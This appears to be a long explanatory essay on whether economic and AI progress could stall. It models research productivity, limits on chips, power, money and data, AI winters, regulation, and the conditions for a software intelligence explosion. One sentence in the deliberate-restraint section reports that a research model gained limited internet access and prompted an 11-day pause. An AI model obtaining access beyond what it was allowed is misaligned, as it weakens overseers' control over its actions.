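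Fertility could recover, but *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) makes the most careful case that it won't. The paper separates the birth rate in a given year from the number of children that a generation of women has over a lifetime. The yearly rate can fall when women postpone having children and rise again when they stop postponing, even if family size doesn't change. Lifetime numbers determine whether a population replaces itself, and where these have fallen low, they have not rebounded. Government incentives for parents can also change the yearly rate substantially while barely changing lifetime numbers.

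Even the recoveries in yearly fertility rates have mostly not lasted. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but 32 of those have since fallen back below 1.5. No one has observed ultra-low fertility for more than a few decades, so this evidence can't establish what will happen over centuries. High-fertility religious groups might also make up a larger share of the population by then. But it is safer to assume that low fertility will last several more decades.

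World population will probably grow until at least the 2050s, and the number of researchers could keep rising after that. So a shrinking population could prolong a plateau but probably wouldn't start one before mid-century. China, Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, which do much of the world's research, will face this pressure earlier because their populations have already peaked.

### Could fewer births raise productivity?

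Seventy years of data seem to contradict the Empty Planet. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth between 1970 and 2020. A country with one fewer birth per 100 people ended up with about 27 percent higher output per working-age adult, and its total output was no lower. Countries with lower birth rates also had faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP) and more patents for labour-saving technology. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that firms short of young workers develop and adopt machines to do the work instead.

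Smith doubts that birth rates caused the difference. The result across countries loses statistical significance once the analysis controls for initial education, urbanisation and region. A similar result within the United States is more robust, but it could reflect talented people and high-technology firms moving to the same cities after 1970. The data also don't include fertility rates like today's. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which summarises the study favourably, cautions that larger and faster changes are coming, such as a possible fall in China's working-age population from 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100.

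Even if the finding is right, it does not test Jones's model, because a country with few births can buy robots invented abroad and the world as a whole cannot. Acemoglu and colleagues found that military deaths in the Second World War, which mostly removed young men, predicted higher output per worker later on, while total war deaths predicted lower output. A shortage of young workers may well encourage automation, but a smaller population seems to have been a drawback in itself.

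### Untapped talent and better institutions

The philosopher William MacAskill has written that if the population shrinks, "the entire world will be in the position of Switzerland", with too few people to drive much progress. Schliesser (2022) objects in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that neither MacAskill nor Jones considers what would happen if the rest of the world were as well educated as Switzerland.

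Jones had estimated something close to this in his review the same year. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as researchers. China and India each have more people than the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and many people there who could have been inventors never had the education or the opportunity. Jones thinks development could multiply the number of researchers by 3 or even 7, which would eventually raise technology by 44 or 91 percent. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Women, another neglected source of talent, made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points to annual American growth over a century.

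These effects are large next to a growth rate of 0.44 percent. Suppose research effort in the worked example triples over 50 years and then stays constant. At the end of that period, technology is still growing by 0.86 percent a year, about twice as fast as it would have without the extra researchers. Fifty years later, the rate has fallen to 0.38 percent. The supply of new talent is finite, but it could delay stagnation by decades, which is long enough to matter for most plans.

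Schliesser also complains that MacAskill neglects institutions. In the equation, better funding rules or less paperwork for scientists would raise a. With a constant number of researchers, doubling a overnight would raise growth from 1.3 to 2.6 percent, but growth would fall back to 1.3 percent after 13 years and to 0.53 percent after 50. Keeping growth at 1.3 percent would require doubling a every 18 years. Fort and colleagues suspect that the real problem is how existing inventions spread between firms. Reformers might achieve more by helping them spread, although that too would yield a one-off gain.

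### How much depends on β

Jones reports values of β from 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. His economy-wide estimate of 3 depends on how well economists measure technology and research, and he concedes that they may have overstated the rise in the research share. If they have, or if growth has been faster than measured, the difficulty of finding ideas is rising more slowly than he assumes. Halving β changes the worked example as follows.

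| | β = 3 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effort needed to sustain 1.3% | 3.9% | 1.95% |
| Growth after 50 years of constant effort | 0.44% | 0.66% |
| Growth after 100 years of constant effort | 0.27% | 0.44% |
| Ceiling if effort shrinks 1% a year | 1.7 times | 2.06 times |

With constant effort, halving β doubles the time a given slowdown takes, so growth falls to 0.44 percent in 100 years instead of 50. Allowing for duplication has a similar effect. If λ is 0.75, the same historical data imply a β of about 2, and the ceiling rises to 2.1 times the present level. A constant number of researchers could sustain growth for centuries only if β were very close to zero, and a shrinking number could not do so even then.

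The value of β also determines how soon slower growth in research effort affects the economy. Jones considers an economy growing by 2 percent a year whose research effort can sustain only 1 percent. Growth falls halfway to the lower rate in 14 years if β is 3, but takes about 200 years to do so if β is 0.2. At the higher value, the slower hiring of researchers since 2003 should already be holding growth back. American TFP growth did drop at about that time, but the drop was far too large and sudden for a gradual change in research hiring to explain more than a small part of it.

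## What AI progress runs on, and how each input could run short

Slower hiring of researchers would hold AI back gradually, but AI also depends on inputs that could run short within a few years. The most important is compute, the calculation used to train or run a model. Compute requires chips, electricity and a lot of money. A model also needs data to learn from and people to design it.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations by its estimate.

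### Chips and memory

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers have increased their training compute faster than chip supply has grown, partly by training for longer and taking a larger share of the world's chips.

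The length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods. It expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If runs then stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4) unless developers add chips faster.

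The leading developers' share of chips can't keep rising indefinitely either. If a training run used 2 percent of the world's new AI capacity today, and that share doubled every year, training runs would need all of the new capacity in less than six years. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may hold a much larger share of global compute within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as total chip production.

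Memory is now the tightest part of the supply chain. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. AI has already drawn memory away from other products. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). High prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so the shortage is more likely to delay AI by a few years than to stop it.

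In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether chips, power, data or the latency wall would stop training from growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The latency wall limits the speed of training because its steps must happen in order, however many chips are used. Epoch AI judged runs of 2 × 10^29 operations feasible by 2030, about 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If training grew fivefold a year, it would increase 400-fold in under four years, so developers would reach that limit in 2029.

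### Electricity

In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the present level (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Earlier in the year, it had projected 950 terawatt-hours, with use by AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030.

Tripling in five years means growth of about 25 percent a year. If AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, computation per unit of electricity will have to double every year (2.5 / 1.25) to fit that projection. That is demanding, given that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by only 49 percent a year. If the IEA is right, growth in compute will probably slow before 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and judges that present trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all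 continue until then. The IEA's projection could easily be too low, because electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025.

The difficulty of supplying power is mostly local. The IEA's outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a total planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, according to Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is roughly the United Kingdom's peak demand. Epoch AI projects that the largest single training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, or 8 to 32 percent of those sites' combined planned capacity. Few places can supply that much, although developers can spread a run across several locations.

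Construction also takes time. Epoch AI has argued that compute growth will slow because larger data centres take longer to build. xAI completed a 300-megawatt site in 122 days, but sites above a gigawatt usually take years. The gap may be narrowing, because Epoch now estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. It once expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it to have more than twice the computing power of today's largest data centre by January 2028.

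Developers can avoid slow grid connections by generating power on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. But a data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, and gas turbines are scarce after orders jumped by 70 percent in 2025. Better use of the existing grid could help more. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for connections worldwide, including power plants and batteries as well as data centres. New grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects connect soon. For example, a data centre might connect earlier under such rules if it agreed to use less power when demand peaks.

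Local opposition is harder to solve with engineering. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Most of the country held no such vote, and developers can build elsewhere in the US or abroad. But opposition could slow the construction boom considerably if whole states or countries did the same.

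### Money

The largest technology companies have kept spending more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

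These companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, but they are nearing the limit of what profits can cover. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to a ten-year low of $7 billion in the second quarter, according to *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), a review of the earnings season by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Google's quarterly free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public. In the same quarter, Google, Meta and Microsoft took on almost $900 billion in new AI commitments, including multi-year leases and power contracts.

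Further growth will therefore depend on lenders and shareholders. They have some reason for confidence, since cloud revenue grew by 82 percent at Google, 43 percent at Microsoft and 37 percent at Amazon over the year. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned that a data centre usually starts earning revenue two years after it is completed. Investors must keep funding new sites before they know how well the previous ones did.

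The IEA expects about $4 trillion of data-centre investment by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (东方财富网, 2026). That averages $800 billion a year over five years, not much more than four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because some of the companies' money goes to warehouses and other assets, but the IEA's figure still leaves little room for investment to keep growing at its present rate.

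### Data and training environments

Language models first learn by predicting human-written text. For the standard model design, the best way to use more compute is to increase model size and training text at about the same rate. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore requires about 2.2 times (√5) as much text each year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

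Developers can reuse text, have models write more of it, or train on images and video. They also rely increasingly on training environments, which are sets of tasks that can be scored automatically. A model attempts each task many times and learns from its successful attempts. This works especially well for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can grade millions of attempts quickly. It is harder to apply to running a company or developing a drug, where results take months or years. A shortage of good environments could therefore leave AI excellent at mathematics but not transformative, even with plenty of compute.

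### Human researchers

The world's research workforce is growing slowly, but AI companies can expand much faster by hiring from universities and other industries. If 100,000 of the world's nearly 10 million researchers worked on AI and that number grew by 20 percent a year, in 25 years the field would need about as many researchers as the whole world has today. Long before then, it would be hiring people with less aptitude for the work. Labour is probably the least urgent limit on AI progress, and the one that AI might remove by doing the research.

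### When training reaches one percent of world output

Steady growth in training compute would soon become unaffordable. One way to date that limit is to estimate when a single training run would cost one percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion.

Training Grok 4 would take about 350 million chip-hours on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At $2 an hour, that costs $700 million. If spending has followed its trend since Grok 4, the largest run now costs about $4 billion. A cautious starting figure is $1 billion.

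Because hardware gets 49 percent cheaper to use each year, in the sense that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, fivefold growth in compute raises costs by a factor of 5 / 1.49 = 3.36. This is close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI observes. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, so relative to output the cost rises 3.26-fold (3.36 / 1.03). The time to reach one percent is

t = ln(1,200 / present cost in billions) / ln(3.26)

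Spending would reach the limit in 6.0 years if it starts at $1 billion and in 4.8 years if it starts at $4 billion, so between late 2031 and late 2032. If hardware didn't improve, spending that starts at $1 billion would reach the limit in 4.5 years, so cheaper chips add only a year and a half. Raising the limit to 10 percent of world output would add another two years.

One percent is a useful comparison because spending by the whole AI industry is only now approaching it, though it is not a fixed limit. According to Epoch AI, AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year, and faster growth in chip production would require "dramatic economic changes".

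Once AI spending can grow no faster than the economy, only better chips keep compute growing faster. The table shows how much compute growth would slow.

| Case | Annual growth in compute | Years for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 5-fold | 5.7 |
| Spending grows 3% a year, chips improve 49% | 1.53-fold | 21.5 |
| Spending grows 0.8%, chips improve 49% | 1.50-fold | 22.6 |
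| Spending grows 0.8%, chips improve 22% | 1.23-fold | 44 |
| Spending grows 0.8%, chips stop improving | 1.008-fold | over 1,100 |

Economic stagnation makes little difference by itself. Cutting economic growth from 3 to 0.8 percent adds about a year to the time a 10,000-fold increase takes, while slower progress in chips adds decades. Stagnation would slow AI progress mostly indirectly, if chipmakers could no longer afford to keep increasing their research budgets. Growth in chip density would halve in 14 years if research effort stayed constant, as calculated in the previous section.

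### The argument for a slowdown after 2030

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a stronger conclusion from similar numbers. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–29, so matching the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. The figures in the table imply nearly the same slowdown, since compute now doubles 2.3 times a year and would double 0.6 times a year at 1.53-fold annual growth.

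The essay adds two reasons why later progress might be harder still. Natural text will run out at about the same time, so the next scale-up will not have the fresh data that helped the last one. Training in reasoning may also mostly draw out abilities that a model already gained from text, instead of creating new ones. If AI has not crossed the most important thresholds by about 2030, it could take decades more. If this is right, transformative AI will probably arrive either fairly soon or much later, with a lower chance per year in between.

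The main counterargument is that developers keep getting more out of the same compute. Suppose better software makes each unit of compute three times as useful every year. Useful compute would now be growing 15-fold a year (5 × 3). Once spending hits its limit, it would grow 4.6-fold a year (1.53 × 3), so the same progress would take 1.8 times as long, instead of 3.8 times as long without the software gains. The IEA found that better software and hardware together have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year, which is some evidence that efficiency is improving quickly.

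Progress can also come from a change of method. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale built from many benchmarks, have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. More compute during reasoning explains part of the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but a smooth forecast based on training compute would not have predicted the faster rise. The essay's doubt about reasoning is also harder to sustain now, because reasoning models have since helped to solve open mathematical problems whose answers were not in any text available to them.

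A weakness in the reply is that researchers discover efficiency gains by running experiments, which need compute. If the supply of compute grows more slowly, software may improve more slowly too. The size of this effect is a central question about AI that does its own research.

The money limit alone would slow AI progress but not stall it. If training compute grows 1.53-fold a year, it still increases about 70-fold in a decade. The IEA also thinks investment in chip factories and energy equipment could make growth after 2030 faster than it projects. The best AI systems would barely improve for twenty years only if hardware and software both stopped getting much better, or if people stopped paying for new systems.

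### Two earlier AI winters

People have stopped paying before. An "AI winter" is a period in which disappointed funders abandon the field.

The first followed two decades of bold promises. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated some 60 Russian sentences into English, and its developers suggested that machine translation could be solved within three to five years. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. A committee of American scientists known as ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the US government withdrew most of its support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, after which most British universities lost their funding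 for it. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its spending on AI around the same time.

Funding for AI returned after six to ten years. Companies began buying "expert systems", programs that applied hundreds of rules collected from specialists. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and hold conversations, and Britain and the United States responded with large programmes.

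The second winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and just as fast. Expert systems proved expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. DARPA cut its AI funding again, and Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without achieving its main aims. The field partly recovered in the 1990s, often under other names such as machine learning, but investors did not return in large numbers for 25 years, until neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012.

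Research continued during those 25 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, speech recognition became a commercial product, and researchers developed many of the neural-network methods that later models used. Both winters began during the American productivity slump that followed 1973, so that period is the closest precedent for a multi-decade plateau. But it was far from a plateau, because AI kept improving and average incomes kept growing.

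### A crash in AI shares

A crash today would have a different cause from either AI winter. In the 1970s, a few government agencies could end most AI research because it had almost no customers. AI companies now have large and growing revenue, and even if investors lost faith, customers would probably keep paying for systems they already find useful. The danger is that companies have promised to spend much more than they earn. If revenue falls short of expectations, shares could fall, lenders could demand higher interest, and developers would probably cancel their largest training runs first.

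Compute would keep growing through a severe crash. With sales rising 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past year (1 − 1/2.5). If spending on chips halved while each dollar bought 49 percent more performance than the year before, the world would still add about 45 percent to its computing power in the next year (0.6 × 0.5 × 1.49), down from 150 percent, before subtracting worn-out chips. Bankrupt firms' data centres would also stay in use under new owners.

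The dot-com crash is a closer parallel than the AI winters. Investors' losses lasted much longer than the interruption to progress. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, lost almost 80 percent of its value between 2000 and 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. Internet use kept growing throughout, and productivity surged in industries that adopted the technology in the early 2000s.

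AI is more vulnerable now than during the earlier winters, when buyers of ordinary computers paid for faster chips and AI researchers benefited for free. AI is now among the chip industry's most important customers, so a long slump in AI could also slow the hardware progress that would help the field recover. A crash would probably set AI back several years. It could start a stall of decades only if investors funded the technology again and it failed again.

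### Deliberate restraint

AI progress could also stall because people decide to stop it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons for growth to fall below trend, alongside investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy.

Deliberate limits on AI have so far been brief. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in autumn 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were back within three weeks. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in a San Francisco court to block further development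 of the most advanced models at five companies, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A ruling in their favor could have larger effects, but it would not bind developers in China.

Nuclear power shows that restraint on a technology can last for decades. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the mid-1990s. Public fear and strict rules contributed, but so did high building costs and the availability of coal and gas. Countries lost little by giving up nuclear power, but one that gave up AI while its rivals kept going might lose much more. A lasting halt to AI development would therefore need an agreement that included at least the United States and China.

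Such an agreement would become harder to enforce every year. Suppose a treaty banned training runs that use more computation than $1 billion buys today. If chips kept improving at their present rate, a run at that limit would cost about $19 million after ten years and $340,000 after twenty, which many thousands of organisations could afford. Better software would lower the price further. A treaty meant to last for decades would therefore have to control chips and perhaps research as well as large training runs. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Inspectors could therefore watch those factories much more easily than every data centre, but only as long as no country built a supply chain of its own.

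## When AI that does research can outrun diminishing returns

The growth calculations so far assume that people do the research and that their number grows slowly. But a developer could run more AI researchers whenever it bought more chips or made its software more efficient. These AI researchers would improve the software further, so the same chips could run still more of them. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on the two exponents in the idea production function.

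### The feedback condition

Suppose AI can do everything that human AI researchers do, and its developer has a fixed stock of chips. Let A be software efficiency, so that when A doubles, a task needs half as much compute. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, which makes research effort S proportional to A. Replacing S with A in the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ−β)

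where c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio r = λ/β captures this in one number. It is the *returns to software research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. With r above 1, progress accelerates without any more chips or people, which many writers call a software intelligence explosion. With r below 1, progress slows.

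Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table compares two values of β. In both columns λ is 0.6, so twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace of software progress according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

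| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times as long | 1.2 times as long |
| Tenth doubling | 2.4 months | 23 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 1.2 months | 11.5 years |

Even in the accelerating case, progress takes five years to become ten times as fast, and by then the software is 10 billion times as efficient. Efficiency could easily hit a physical limit before that point, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because of such limits.

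Even in the slowing case, AI researchers could keep progress going for decades without ever causing an explosion. After 20 years on the same chips, the software is about 12,000 times as efficient as at the start. With a constant number of human researchers and the same β, it would be only about 80 times as efficient.

### Estimates of r

If research effort and technology have both grown steadily for a long time, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Software often improves in jumps instead. The chess program Stockfish, for example, became much more efficient in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) developed methods that allow for random fluctuations, and estimated r at about 0.8 for Stockfish. But often, none of the measures of research effort they tried fitted the data significantly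 better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0).

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI applied one of these methods to AI itself, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates of r for the three fields they examined were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are wide: 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the range for language models excludes a fading loop (r below 1), and only narrowly.

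Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by what OpenAI used between 2022 and 2025. In continuously compounded terms, its compute spending grew by about 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85 and software efficiency in the field by 1.1. Compute accounted for about two-thirds of research spending, so

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate of r is just below 1. It ignores the academic research that OpenAI drew on, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's own. Including that research would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise r.

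The speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β, which affects how long each doubling takes, and not only on their ratio, r. Chan and colleagues average the paper-based estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about 18 months. But a λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and trust only the ratio. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speedup takes about three years.

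All these estimates come from years in which compute grew enormously. Some new methods work well only in large models, so part of the apparent improvement in software may be the result of more compute. That would make the estimates of r too high for a developer whose supply of chips had stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools, which would make them too low.

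Other researchers have combined this evidence with their own judgement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years into one. These estimates are informed guesses that apply only if AI fully automates the research.

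### When research needs experiments

The simple loop treats research as pure thought. AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and better software may not supply enough of it. Economists represent this with a production function in which compute and labour are imperfect substitutes:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour by people or AI, and γ sets how much compute matters. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is below 0, a shortage of either input eventually limits research, however plentiful the other is. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is below 0.

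Suppose compute and labour matter equally (γ = 0.5), compute stays fixed and ρ is −0.2. More labour then has the following effect.

| Increase in labour | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold |
| 1 million-fold | 24-fold |
| Unlimited | 32-fold |

Davidson uses the same value of ρ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This limit rules out a runaway explosion but still allows a very large burst. One year of 30-fold effort achieves as much as 30 years at the present level if λ is 1, or nearly eight years if λ is 0.6. Progress would then slow because research effort could not rise any further.

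Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for an explosion changes with σ.

| Compute and labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easy to substitute (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | r × labour's share of research above 1 |
| Hard to substitute (σ below 1) | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

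They consider a negative β implausible because it would let even a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion. So if σ is below 1, software alone almost certainly can't cause one.

To estimate σ, they compared wages, compute prices and staff numbers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, to see whether firms use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The firms used much more, which gave a σ of 2.58 and means that compute and labour easily replace each other. They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because testing an idea for a large model may require training another large model. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

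The results disagree because, relative to wages, the price of compute fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Measured by the price of compute, firms that devoted a larger share of spending to it appeared to be switching to the cheaper input. But models grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Measured by the price of those experiments, firms spent a larger share on the input whose price was rising, as they would if they could not do without it.

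Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute that year and final training runs only 10 percent. The definitions may differ, but this ratio of experiments to training is nine to one, far from the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

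A better way to settle the matter would be to measure how well small experiments predict what works in large models. If researchers can learn from an experiment one-thousandth the size of a frontier model, the same compute allows a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small models already work. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) presents evidence that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. History gives some support to the optimists, since compute per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude without either compute or the number of researchers becoming a hard limit. That argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less.

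Experiments also take time. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Some steps take seconds, but large training runs can take three months or more. Ord expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over from people and then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, until the software approaches its limits. This would still be an extraordinary change, and it fits how research works better than infinite progress in a few years would.

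### How much research AI must take over

The intermediate case, σ = 1, gives a simple estimate of how much automation an explosion needs. If AI does a share s of the research, measured by its contribution to the result, progress accelerates when s × r is above 1. The threshold is 1/r:

| r | Share AI must do |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Impossible, even at 100% |
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 1.4 | 71% |
| 1.9 | 53% |

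Research also requires compute for experiments. If compute contributes two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, AI can contribute at most one-third, even if it replaces every human researcher. An explosion would then need an r above 3. All their central estimates of r are below 3, and only the very top of their range for language models reaches it.

Preventing stagnation takes much less automation than causing an explosion. With Jones's β of 3, research effort must rise by 3.9 percent a year to keep American technology growing at 1.3 percent. Suppose the number of human researchers stays constant, every research task is essential, and AI does its tasks well at negligible cost. People can then concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. If AI does half of the tasks, they get through twice as much research, and if it does 90 percent, ten times as much. The share of tasks that only people can do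 must therefore shrink by 3.9 percent a year. AI would have to do 54 percent of research tasks after 20 years, 86 percent after 50 and 98 percent after 100.

The first of these targets looks achievable. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. AI research is unusually easy to automate, though, because it happens on computers, whereas much of the research behind economic growth depends on slow physical experiments.

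The calculation also shows why the kind of AI progress matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let a chip do more AI research from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. More efficient software provides more copies of the same AI researcher, which helps little if they all lack a skill that more capable software would add. When only 10 percent of tasks still need people, halving that share lets the same number of people complete twice as much research, while doubling the number of AI copies adds almost nothing.

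### Feedback through the whole economy

AI can advance both through better software and by raising economic output, some of which pays for more chips, robots and laboratories. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which this kind of automation makes growth accelerate.

A simplified version has two loops. Suppose machines, including AI, do a share θ (theta) of the work in both production and research, the number of people is constant, and the stock of machines grows as fast as output. If output grows at a rate g, the additional machines raise output growth directly by θg. They also make research effort grow by θg, which in the long run makes technology grow by r × θg. Together they contribute

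θg + rθg = θ(1 + r) × g

Economic growth accelerates if θ(1 + r) is above 1. Jones's β of 3 is equivalent to about 4.5 when A stands for total factor productivity (TFP), which makes r about 0.22. Machines would then have to do more than about 82 percent of the work for growth to accelerate. Capital now earns roughly one-third of income, so θ(1 + r) is about 0.4.

An r of 0.22 is far too low for ideas alone to cause explosive growth, but the economy can still accelerate because machines also help make more machines. If machines did all the work, θ would be 1 and any positive r would be enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the more general point that standard growth models produce explosive growth once an economy can build more workers by reinvesting its output.

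The simplified version holds θ fixed as machines become more abundant. If the remaining human tasks are hard to replace, they will increasingly limit growth, and automating a fixed share of tasks will not be enough. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of 2026 work by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome these bottlenecks. The result is theoretical, because nobody knows which tasks will be hardest to automate.

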